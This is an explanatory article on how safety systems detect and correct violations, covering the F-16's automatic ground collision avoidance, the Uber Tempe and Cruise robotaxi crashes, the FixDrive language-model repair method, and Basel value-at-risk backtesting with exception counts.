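Waiting also makes the flag more accurate. Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, for instance to fire at a target, and nearly all of them pull up in time, so most flags at 2,600 feet in the example would be false. With each further half-second, more of the pilots who were going to recover have pulled up, and those still diving at 1,600 feet are mostly the ones who need help. The first pilot the system saved was making a steep strafing attack, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the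 fly-up came split seconds before impact.

The designers still had to find out how early the system could take over before pilots considered it a nuisance. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes flight tests in which pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The tests gave the engineers a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop regarding a recovery as a nuisance and the last moment when a recovery at full performance just clears the ground. The system has to trigger within that window. Earlier projects had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but a limit in seconds turned out to be the same for all aircraft.

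### Why preventing collisions comes last

The system has three top-level requirements, in order of priority:

- Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
- Do not impede: it must not stop pilots from carrying out their mission.
- Avoid collisions with the ground.

When two of the system's priorities conflict, the higher one takes precedence. Griffin and colleagues write that the system becomes inactive if preventing a collision might damage the aircraft or interfere with the mission. The designers thus accepted a higher false negative rate in return for a lower false positive rate.

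This order of priorities is unusual for a safety system, but it makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off. If a version could prevent 98% of crashes but annoyed a third of pilots so much that they turned it off, it would prevent only about 65%. A version that could prevent 90% and that everyone left on would prevent far more. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, which supports the designers' choice. The sample is small, and these experimental test pilots knew the system far better than ordinary squadron pilots would.

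Lyons and colleagues also worry that pilots might trust the system too much. Two arrows on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as a fly-up approaches. They help the pilot anticipate it, but a pilot could also use them to fly closer to the ground than before.

The Air Force tested both kinds of error. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a last flight that combined very low flying with typical accident profiles. An engineer on the design team reported that the jet flew low enough to kick up desert dirt without a nuisance activation. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, counts 1,670 automatic fly-ups in 103 test flights "without a single failure". That is good evidence that the manoeuvre works, but zero failures in 1,670 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure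 rate of up to about 0.18%, at 95% confidence. The pilots were also alert and set up these dives on purpose. One low-level flight without a nuisance activation is much weaker evidence of how often such activations would occur over years of ordinary flying.

### Saves and losses

The latest dated official count of aircraft saved appears to be from April 2022. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports it as 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Lockheed Martin's undated page also lists 12 F-16s, along with 13 pilots. In May 2026, Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reported that the F-16 system was still being expanded and upgraded, but gave no new total.

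A save is hard to define, because nobody can observe what the pilot would have done without the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 events as saves. According to Popular Science, Lockheed Martin accepts only one, from Alaska in June 2020, in which a disoriented pilot had rolled the jet to 135 degrees. In one of the others, in 2016, the pilot heard an alert at 1,540 feet above the sea and recovered without an automatic fly-up. The Safety Center calls this a save because the pilot had not noticed the descent and would probably have hit the water or gone below the 1,000-foot floor. The F-22 has a simpler version of the system that uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot, which leaves more room for interpretation about what counts as a save. The evidence for a save is strongest when the pilot was unconscious, although in both F-16 cases reported by Popular Science the pilots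 woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

Most of the known losses involved aircraft without the system. F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in late 2014, when the Air Force had just begun installing it. By 2022, about two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had it. Older F-16s have analogue flight computers with no software to modify. Griffin and colleagues put the number of these aircraft at about 1,400 worldwide. Their solution was to add digital processors in the old computer's spare slots.

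NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that Taiwan's F-16V fleet did not yet have Auto GCAS when one of its aircraft crashed into the sea on 6 January 2026. It also lists a collision with a mountain in 2018 and fatal crashes after pilots lost consciousness in 2020 and 2022. A month before the 2026 crash, another pilot fainted and his aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before a fellow pilot's radio calls woke him. Taiwan's defence minister expects installation to begin at the end of 2026 and finish by the end of 2027. A former F-16 instructor cautioned against blaming the January crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS depends on the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

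These figures count saves but not nuisance activations or crashes in equipped aircraft, so they don't give an error rate. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind, but 98% was the design goal, which engineers set by looking at past accidents.

### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, a design in which a main controller operates the system and a supervisor intervenes only when safety is at risk. The main controller can be a person or, as *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) points out, a complex flight controller whose safety is difficult to verify. Runtime assurance lets engineers use such a controller without first proving that it is safe.

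The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) divides it into an unverified main controller, a verified backup controller, and a verified monitor that switches between them. In the F-16, the pilot is the main controller, the fly-up is the backup, and the collision prediction is the monitor. Simplex switches control all at once, while other forms adjust the main controller's commands gradually.

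A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from there, keeps the system safe from then on. Under the switching rule, the monitor lets the main controller continue at each check only if every state it could reach before the next check is recoverable. Otherwise the backup takes over at once. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe, however poor the main controller is, because either the main controller stays among the recoverable states until the next check or the backup takes over from a state in which it can still recover.

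The backup must keep the aircraft safe from then on, so a climb that clears one ridge but ends in front of a higher one is not enough. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) deals with this by extending the backup's planned commands until the aircraft is permanently safe. The monitor checks each plan during flight, so the backup needs no proof in advance. In simulations with several F-16s, the combined system was safe even though the main controller and the backup were both flawed.

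The guarantee does not limit false alarms. A monitor that switched to the backup at 20,000 feet would satisfy the guarantee, but no pilot would accept it. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, say that researchers working on ground-collision avoidance have paid too little attention to limiting false alarms.

### What breaks the guarantee

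The proof depends on the accuracy of the monitor's information. In the earlier example, where the margin is 100 feet, if the map shows a ridge 150 feet lower than it is, the aircraft hits the ridge even though the software has worked correctly. The first version of Auto GCAS, in the mid-1980s, measured height above the ground with a radar altimeter and needed no map. But the radar pointed straight down and could not detect a hill ahead, so engineers changed to digital maps in 1992.

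A wrong model of the aircraft has the same effect. If the pull-up takes five seconds instead of four, the jet in the example loses 1,750 feet, 150 feet more than it has available. Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests*, tested a related system for large aircraft on a Learjet, using simulated terrain. He recommended controlling the flight-path angle more precisely and continuing to check the terrain during the manoeuvre.

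The system may also be unrecoverable before the backup takes over, for example because a pilot switches the monitor on too late in a dive, and then no switching rule helps. More escape routes can make more states recoverable, and large aircraft need them because they can't pull up as hard as a fighter. Trombetta's software calculates three or five paths, waits until all of them would hit the terrain, and then chooses the one with the longest time to impact. A time margin ensures that it acts before even that path becomes unsafe. He concluded that three paths are enough if all of them climb.

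Finally, a component can fail. Some parts of Auto GCAS run on computers without a backup, so the flight control system includes monitors that check whether an automatic recovery would be safe. If not, the "do no harm" rule keeps the system inactive. This makes a fault less likely to force a healthy aircraft into a sudden 5 g pull-up, but it also leaves an unconscious pilot unprotected until someone repairs the fault.

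## Violation detection in automated cars

Predicting whether a car will hit a pedestrian is harder than predicting whether a fighter jet will hit the ground, because the ground is fixed and mapped, while a pedestrian can stop, turn round or run. The car's software has to detect an object, classify it, predict its path, and compare that path with the car's planned path. If the paths meet, the software flags a likely collision and selects a response.

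Two crashes in the US show how violation detection and corrective action can fail at different points. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a car's software detected the danger late and then waited a second before responding. In San Francisco in 2023, a car correctly detected a collision and stopped, but then drove on with a pedestrian underneath it.

### How the Tempe car lost track of a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. An employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs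 the software's decisions from the car's data.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and used the class to predict how the object would move. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the classification changed.

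| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
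| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The correct classification might not have been necessary, though, because her successive positions would have shown that something was moving across the road towards the car's lane. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when its classification changes.

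At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency for the first time, 4.4 seconds after it had detected her.

### Waiting as a filter for false alarms

Uber's software then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression". It told the investigators that it was concerned about false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

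A delay can filter out false alarms because many of them are brief. A mistaken classification may vanish after a few sensor readings, whereas a real obstacle remains. A monitor that responds only to hazards lasting a full second will have a lower false positive rate and still detect most real hazards eventually. But the car keeps moving during the delay, covering about 63 feet every second at 43 mph.

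The table applies this to the Tempe crash, assuming that the durations of false hazards are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.3 seconds. A fraction e^(−T/0.3) of them then last longer than a delay of T seconds. The 0.3-second mean is only an illustration. The impact speeds are computed from the car's recorded speeds, assuming immediate braking at 0.92 g, the deceleration that the Tempe police calculated the car could achieve on that road.

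| Delay before braking | False hazards that still trigger braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0 (stops about 5 feet short) |
| 0.25 seconds | 43% | 15 mph |
| 0.5 seconds | 19% | 24 mph |
| 1 second | 4% | 36 mph |

Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the actual speeds would be somewhat higher. Still, on the assumptions used here, the first quarter of a second removes more than half of the false alarms, while the last half-second removes only another 15% and adds 12 mph to the impact. The false negative rate, as usually calculated, would not reflect the higher impact speed, because the monitor flags the pedestrian in every row.

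The F-16's collision avoidance system also waits, but only until the last moment at which its recovery still works. Uber's delay began when the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a crash. This was because Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, and did not allow the automated system to exceed either limit. A second later, the system could avoid a collision only if the hazard had moved away, had turned out to be false, or had left room to steer round it.

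If the car had started to brake without delay, as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. Its deceleration could increase at only 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. To stop in time within these limits, it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact.

If the permitted braking could not prevent a crash, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as permitted to make the crash less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber has since changed the system to brake up to its limit even when it can't avoid the collision.

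Uber relied mainly on the operator in an emergency, but the software didn't alert her when suppression began. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards where she kept her phone, and she looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It also criticises Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

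### The factory brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system deactivated whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

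Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, with 20 variations in the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the system was meant to handle pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, roughly how fast the car was going. But Volvo's system would have started to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of the difference in outcome comes from what each system did after detecting the danger. The NTSB found that switching off the factory system without fully replacing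 it had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo functions available during automated driving, so the technical conflict was evidently solvable.

### A correct flag and a wrong response in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at an intersection in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. Cruise (2024) released, in a filing to a California regulator, two reports it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by Carnegie Mellon University safety engineer Koopman (2024), combines the reports' timelines and criticises some of their conclusions.

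| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is 21.5 feet from where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a collision |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her |
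| 5.8 | A monitor detects a mismatch between the wheels' speeds |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

Its collision monitor first checked whether there had been a collision by comparing sensor data with a threshold that varied with the situation. It then estimated the severity from the type of object and the side of the car that had made contact, and the severity determined how the car would stop. The monitor correctly detected the collision. To locate the contact, the software used the object's tracked position just before impact. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as an impact on the car's side.

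If the software had recognised a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Instead, it judged the collision to be a side impact and chose an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to the edge of the road. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it moved off to find a better place to stop. Exponent identifies the misjudged side of impact as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. If either the judgement or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

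The type of object mattered less than in Tempe because Cruise's collision monitor treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians. The software stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, but this did not affect its response.

An unrelated monitor ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's movement, a wheel spun, and the wheel speeds no longer matched. The car's software classified this as a malfunction and stopped the car. Without that flag, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The classification was wrong, since the car had not malfunctioned, but stopping happened to be the right response.

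### Whether to move after a collision

Cruise designed the pull-over to bring a car into a "minimal risk condition" away from traffic. Koopman points out that the industry defines this only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest level available.

The cost-sensitive rule from the first section suggests that a car should stay put after any collision that might involve a person, even though a damaged car left in the road may cause another collision or block an ambulance. The city had already complained about Cruise's cars obstructing emergency services. But if dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, staying still is the better choice whenever the probability that someone is under the car is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Just after a collision with a possible pedestrian, the probability is far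 higher than that, even if the most likely classification is "side impact".

Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before it moved. It set off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and was already pulling over when the remote staff connected, within five seconds of the impact. Unlike the car in Tempe, which got closer to a pedestrian during a delay, this car had already stopped and could have waited for the staff without adding to the danger to the person beneath it. Exponent similarly concludes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

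There is more disagreement about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman. Exponent writes that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. Koopman concludes that the robotaxi had enough time to avoid it. Exponent's own calculation supports him, because it shows that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented all contact. The woman landed in the lane at that moment, so a car that reacted only to her landing would have had to brake instantly. But the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds earlier, in full view of the robotaxi's cameras.

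The software did not use this warning because it compared the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian only with the robotaxi's path, not with each other. According to Exponent, a human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent cites reaction times of two to three seconds for unexpected hazards at night and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for expected hazards. Both ranges exceed one second, so an alert to Uber's operator at the start of the one-second suppression would probably also have come too late.

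### What Cruise knew and when

Information about the dragging existed almost immediately, but it took hours to reach the people who needed it. Cruise's notes of later interviews record that one remote operator had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard bumps. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood on the road. An engineer sent the first message to staff across the company at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. The car's full video had become available at 2:14, but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until it finished processing all the other data at 6:28.

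By the time Cruise met its regulators later that day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the staff at these meetings meant to disclose it by playing the full video, but did not mention it themselves. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead anyone and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. When a regulator relies on a company's reports to detect violations, the company can make detection much less sensitive by leaving something out, whatever its motive.

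### Correction by recall

A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall. For an automated car, the recall can be a software update for the whole fleet, which corrects the system's future behaviour and not just a single action. Cruise filed a recall covering 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had opened an investigation on 16 October, after two crash reports from Cruise and two public reports of its cars getting too close to people in crosswalks.

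The recall concerned only the car's behaviour after a collision. According to the regulator's closing summary, NHTSA (2025), Cruise described the defect as an attempt to pull over when the car should remain stationary, which could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise said that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. This claim covers one crash whose details the engineers already knew, so it doesn't show how the software would have handled a different one.

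The investigation had started with a broader question, whether the cars were careful enough around pedestrians. NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports from Cruise, which identified 1,113 of them as involving a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these conflicts ended in a collision, and three of the collisions caused injuries. The car had tried to avoid the person in all five. These numbers can't provide an error rate because they exclude unreported encounters.

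NHTSA closed the investigation on 14 January 2025. By then Cruise had stopped operating and none of its automated cars remained on public roads, so there is no record of violations after the fix to compare with the earlier ones.

Such a comparison would have taken a long time anyway. Cruise had said the October crash was its first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 15 million miles without such an injury to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below one in five million miles. The defect in the recall appeared even more rarely, because a particular kind of collision had to happen first. Engineers have to rely mainly on simulations and staged tests for faults like this.

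### FixDrive and the automatic repair of driving rules

Engineers usually work out by hand why a car broke a rule and how to change its software. *FIXDRIVE* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do part of this work. The system takes the record of a drive in which the car broke a rule and suggests changes to the car's driving strategy. The model runs offline, after the drive, so its slowness doesn't matter.

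FixDrive first looks for two moments in the record. At each time step, it calculates the rule's robustness, or signed margin, from all the data up to that step. The violation moment is the first step at which the robustness is zero or less, and the near-miss moment is the first at which it falls to a chosen threshold δ. With a speed limit of 60 km/h and a δ of 5, the near miss comes when the car reaches 55 km/h and the violation when it reaches 60. The near-miss moment is useful because by the time of the violation it is often too late to see what the car should have done differently.

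The system then sends the language model a picture of the traffic at each moment, with a text giving the rule, the weather, the time between the pictures and the car's current settings. The model replies with a short program in µDrive, a simple language for driving rules, and a fixed template ensures that the program has valid syntax. A µDrive rule might lower the cruising speed to 30 km/h when the car enters a junction on a green light with an obstacle less than 20 metres ahead, and restore the normal speed when the car leaves. People can read such a rule before they install it, which is harder with a method that adjusts the car's path directly.

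Sun and colleagues tested this on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in eight simulated situations that Apollo usually got wrong. They compared the method with REDriver, an earlier method that corrects the planned path while the car is driving. For each situation, they generated 20 suggestions with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and tried each one in the simulator.

| Situation | Runs that Apollo passed | Runs that REDriver passed | FixDrive suggestions that worked |
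|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to give way on a green light | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Entering a junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Entering a junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Getting stuck behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Driving too fast in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Approaching a congested junction | 0% | 0% | 50% |
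| Getting stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

The last column gives the share of suggestions that solved the problem, which is a different measure from the other two columns. Each suggestion that worked passed every run. On average, about half of the suggestions worked, so somebody has to test them and discard the ones that fail.

Each suggestion cost just under $0.08 in model fees, and the analysis took between 3.5 and 12 minutes. The $0.08 per violation in the paper's title is actually the price of one suggestion, which may not work. In the hardest situation, where 15% of suggestions worked, the expected cost of getting the first successful one is about $0.50, and all 20 suggestions cost about $1.50. Even $1.50 is trivial compared with the cost of an engineer's time, but it excludes the simulations needed to test each suggestion.

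The choice of δ is a weaker point. Sun and colleagues tried seven values between 1 and 30, and only 15 led to a successful repair in all eight situations. They then used 15 to produce the main results on the same situations, so the success rates may be lower on new ones. One number also probably can't suit every rule, since a margin of 15 means 15 km/h for a speed limit and 15 metres for a distance.

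A repair can also cause new problems elsewhere. To check, Sun and colleagues applied all 22 of their repair programs to 269 ordinary scenarios supplied with Apollo. The number of completed journeys rose from 244 to 253, and the repaired car completed every journey that the original software had. Accidents fell from nine to eight, a difference too small to show that the car had become safer. The repaired car was slightly faster on average and spent less time standing still, but the researchers roughly estimated that it used a third more energy on one of the three maps.

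All of these tests took place in simulation, which may leave out perception errors like those in the two crashes. FixDrive calculates its margins from the driving record, which includes what the car perceived. In Tempe, the car's software placed the pedestrian outside its path until the last 1.5 seconds, and in San Francisco, the software placed the pedestrian beside the car when she was in front of it. A margin based on such data could show the near miss too late or not at all, and a new driving rule would not help if the car's software has misplaced the pedestrian.

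## Bank risk models corrected by counting exceptions

No single event can break the constraint on a bank's risk model, unlike in the earlier cases, where one order, one dive or one collision was enough. Every day, the model forecasts the one-day value-at-risk (VaR) at the 99% level, which is a loss on the bank's trading positions that the real loss should exceed on only 1% of days. If the VaR is €10m and the bank loses €12m, the model may still be correct, because losses should exceed even a perfect model's forecasts on two or three days a year. The model breaks the constraint only if losses exceed its forecasts on more than 1% of days in the long run.

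Nobody can observe the long run, so supervisors use a count. If L_t is the loss on day t, the daily indicator is

I_t = 1 if L_t > VaR_t, and 0 otherwise

A day on which I_t is 1 is an exception, and X is the number of exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year. Banks call this comparison of past forecasts with results backtesting. The indicator hardly ever misclassifies a day, but errors arise when a supervisor uses X to judge whether the model is accurate.

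### From daily losses to capital requirements

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards on which countries base their banking rules, requires banks to measure each day's result in two ways. The actual result includes the day's trades, while the hypothetical result covers only the previous evening's positions, revalued at the new day's prices. The bank counts exceptions separately for each and uses the higher count.

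The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that VaR assumes positions stay the same, so a loss from trading during the day can exceed it even if the model is sound. The hypothetical result avoids this problem and tests the calculation itself, while the actual result can show that the model misses some of the real volatility. If the bank can't calculate the VaR or the result for a given day, that day counts as an exception. A broken monitor therefore shows up in the count, whereas Citigroup's duplicate-order check raised no alerts while a bug had switched it off.

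The number of exceptions determines a multiplier for the capital requirement calculated with the bank's own model. Capital is the money that absorbs the bank's losses.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Increase over 1.50 | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | green | 1.50 | none | |
| 5 | amber | 1.70 | 13% | 10.8% |
| 6 | amber | 1.76 | 17% | 4.1% |
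| 7 | amber | 1.83 | 22% | 1.4% |
| 8 | amber | 1.88 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 9 | amber | 1.92 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | red | 2.00 | 33% | 0.03% |

In the green zone, supervisors normally do nothing. In the amber zone they raise the requirement, but they should first encourage the bank to provide more information about its model. In the red zone they raise the multiplier automatically or may ban the model. The Bank of England's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) uses an older scale, from 3 to 4, in a worked example. Like the newer scale, it ends a third above its starting point.

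The rule for individual trading desks is simpler. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, can no longer use its model to calculate its capital requirement and must use the regulators' standard method. An accurate model would almost never exceed these limits by chance. But a desk whose losses exceed its 99% forecast on 5% of days, five times the intended rate, still has a 52% chance of staying within the 12-exception limit.

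### How often the count misjudges a model

Suppose that each day has the same probability p of an exception and that the days are independent. X then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of exactly k exceptions is

P(X = k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For an accurate model, p is 0.01. The probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to 89.2%, so an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions. This is the false positive rate of the amber threshold.

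If a model's forecasts cover only 98% of days, p is 0.02 and the same five probabilities are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, a total of 43.9%. This total is the false negative rate, so a model with twice as many exceptions as it should have still falls in the green zone nearly half the time. These results agree with the Basel Committee's table, which is also the source of the other rows below.

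| Days that the forecasts really cover | Green zone | Amber zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The false positive rate is higher than one might expect from the Committee's definition of the amber zone. The zone starts at the smallest number of exceptions for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of having that many or fewer. That number is five, because the chance of five or fewer is 95.88%. However, this figure includes years with exactly five exceptions, which already lead to a higher multiplier. Starting the zone at six would have brought the false positive rate below 5%, but the test would have missed 62% of the models with 98% coverage instead of 44%.

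The 10.8% also applies to one fixed period of 250 days. Over five separate years, an accurate model has about a 43% chance of entering the amber zone at least once. The next section describes the use of tests that stay valid however often someone checks them.

Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, examined how well counting exceptions detects a common modelling mistake. They simulated a bank that assumed a normal distribution when extreme losses were more frequent. The correct 99% VaR was 12% to 29% higher than the bank's, depending on the simulated loss distribution. With 250 days of data, the test behind the Basel zones rejected the bank's model in only 27% to 49% of simulations. When the model was correct, the test still rejected it in 10.5% of simulations, close to the theoretical 10.8%.

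Kratz and co-authors propose counting exceptions at several VaR levels at once to use more of the information in each loss. In 250-day simulations, their most powerful test, with eight levels, detected the mistake 22% to 47% of the time and rejected a correct model only 6.5% of the time. The benefit is clearer with 1,000 days, where the test detected 62% to 95% of the faulty models and the single-level test detected 41% to 82%. For supervisors with only one year of data, the shortage of exceptions matters more than the choice of test.

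### Why the response is graded

The Basel Committee rejected a single threshold because any threshold would lead supervisors to reject too many accurate models or accept too many inaccurate ones. With a threshold of five exceptions, they would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models. With a threshold of ten, they would reject almost no accurate models but would accept 97% of inaccurate models with 98% coverage.

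The precision of a flag also depends on the share of models that are poor. Suppose that one model in ten has 98% coverage and the others are accurate. Of 1,000 models, about 56 of the 100 poor ones and 97 of the 900 accurate ones would have five or more exceptions, so flagging models at five exceptions would have a precision of only 37%. A threshold of ten would raise precision above 90% but catch only three of the 100 poor models. Most models banned at five exceptions would therefore be accurate. A moderate capital increase is easier to justify because it does much less harm when the flag is wrong.

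The Committee chose the size of each increase to bring the capital requirement back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. In a normal distribution, the loss at the 99% level is 1.13 times the loss at the 98% level, and the multiplier rises from 1.50 to 1.70, also a factor of 1.13. The same calculation for six to ten exceptions gives increases of 18% to 33%, within about one percentage point of the official ones. The Committee writes that it also considered extreme losses important in its choice, because they are more frequent in real markets than in a normal distribution, but the multipliers seem to include almost no extra allowance for them.

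### Exceptions that come in clusters

The count of exceptions does not reflect when they occur. Four exceptions spread over a year and four on consecutive days both leave a bank in the green zone, but the consecutive exceptions are more dangerous because the bank has no time to rebuild its capital between losses. They also suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets become more volatile.

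Kratz and colleagues set out two separate conditions that an accurate VaR model has to meet. The first, unconditional coverage, is that exceptions occur on the target share of days. The second, independence, is that an exception on one day doesn't change the probability of an exception on another. *Backtesting Value‐at‐Risk* combines them into a requirement that the probability of an exception always equals the target rate, whatever happened before.

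The best-known test of independence comes from a 1998 paper by the economist Peter Christoffersen. It compares two explanations of the same sequence. In the first, the probability of an exception is the same every day. In the second, it depends on whether the previous day had one, a pattern that statisticians call a first-order Markov chain. Let n_ab be the number of times that a day with indicator a comes just before a day with indicator b. The estimated probability of an exception is

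- after a day without one: q₀ = n₀₁ / (n₀₀ + n₀₁)
- after a day with one: q₁ = n₁₁ / (n₁₀ + n₁₁)
- on any day, if the previous day makes no difference: q = (n₀₁ + n₁₁) / (n₀₀ + n₀₁ + n₁₀ + n₁₁)

The test then calculates how probable the observed sequence is under each explanation:

- without dependence: A = (1 − q)^(n₀₀ + n₁₀) × q^(n₀₁ + n₁₁)
- with dependence: B = (1 − q₀)^n₀₀ × q₀^n₀₁ × (1 − q₁)^n₁₀ × q₁^n₁₁

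The test statistic is 2 × ln(B/A). If exceptions are independent, it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples. Suppose four exceptions fall on consecutive days in the middle of a 250-day period. Of the 249 pairs of consecutive days, 244 are two ordinary days, one is an ordinary day followed by an exception, three are two exceptions, and one is an exception followed by an ordinary day. The estimated probability of an exception is therefore 0.4% after an ordinary day and 75% after an exception. The statistic is 23.5, which is very strong evidence of clustering. Four isolated exceptions give a statistic of 0.13.

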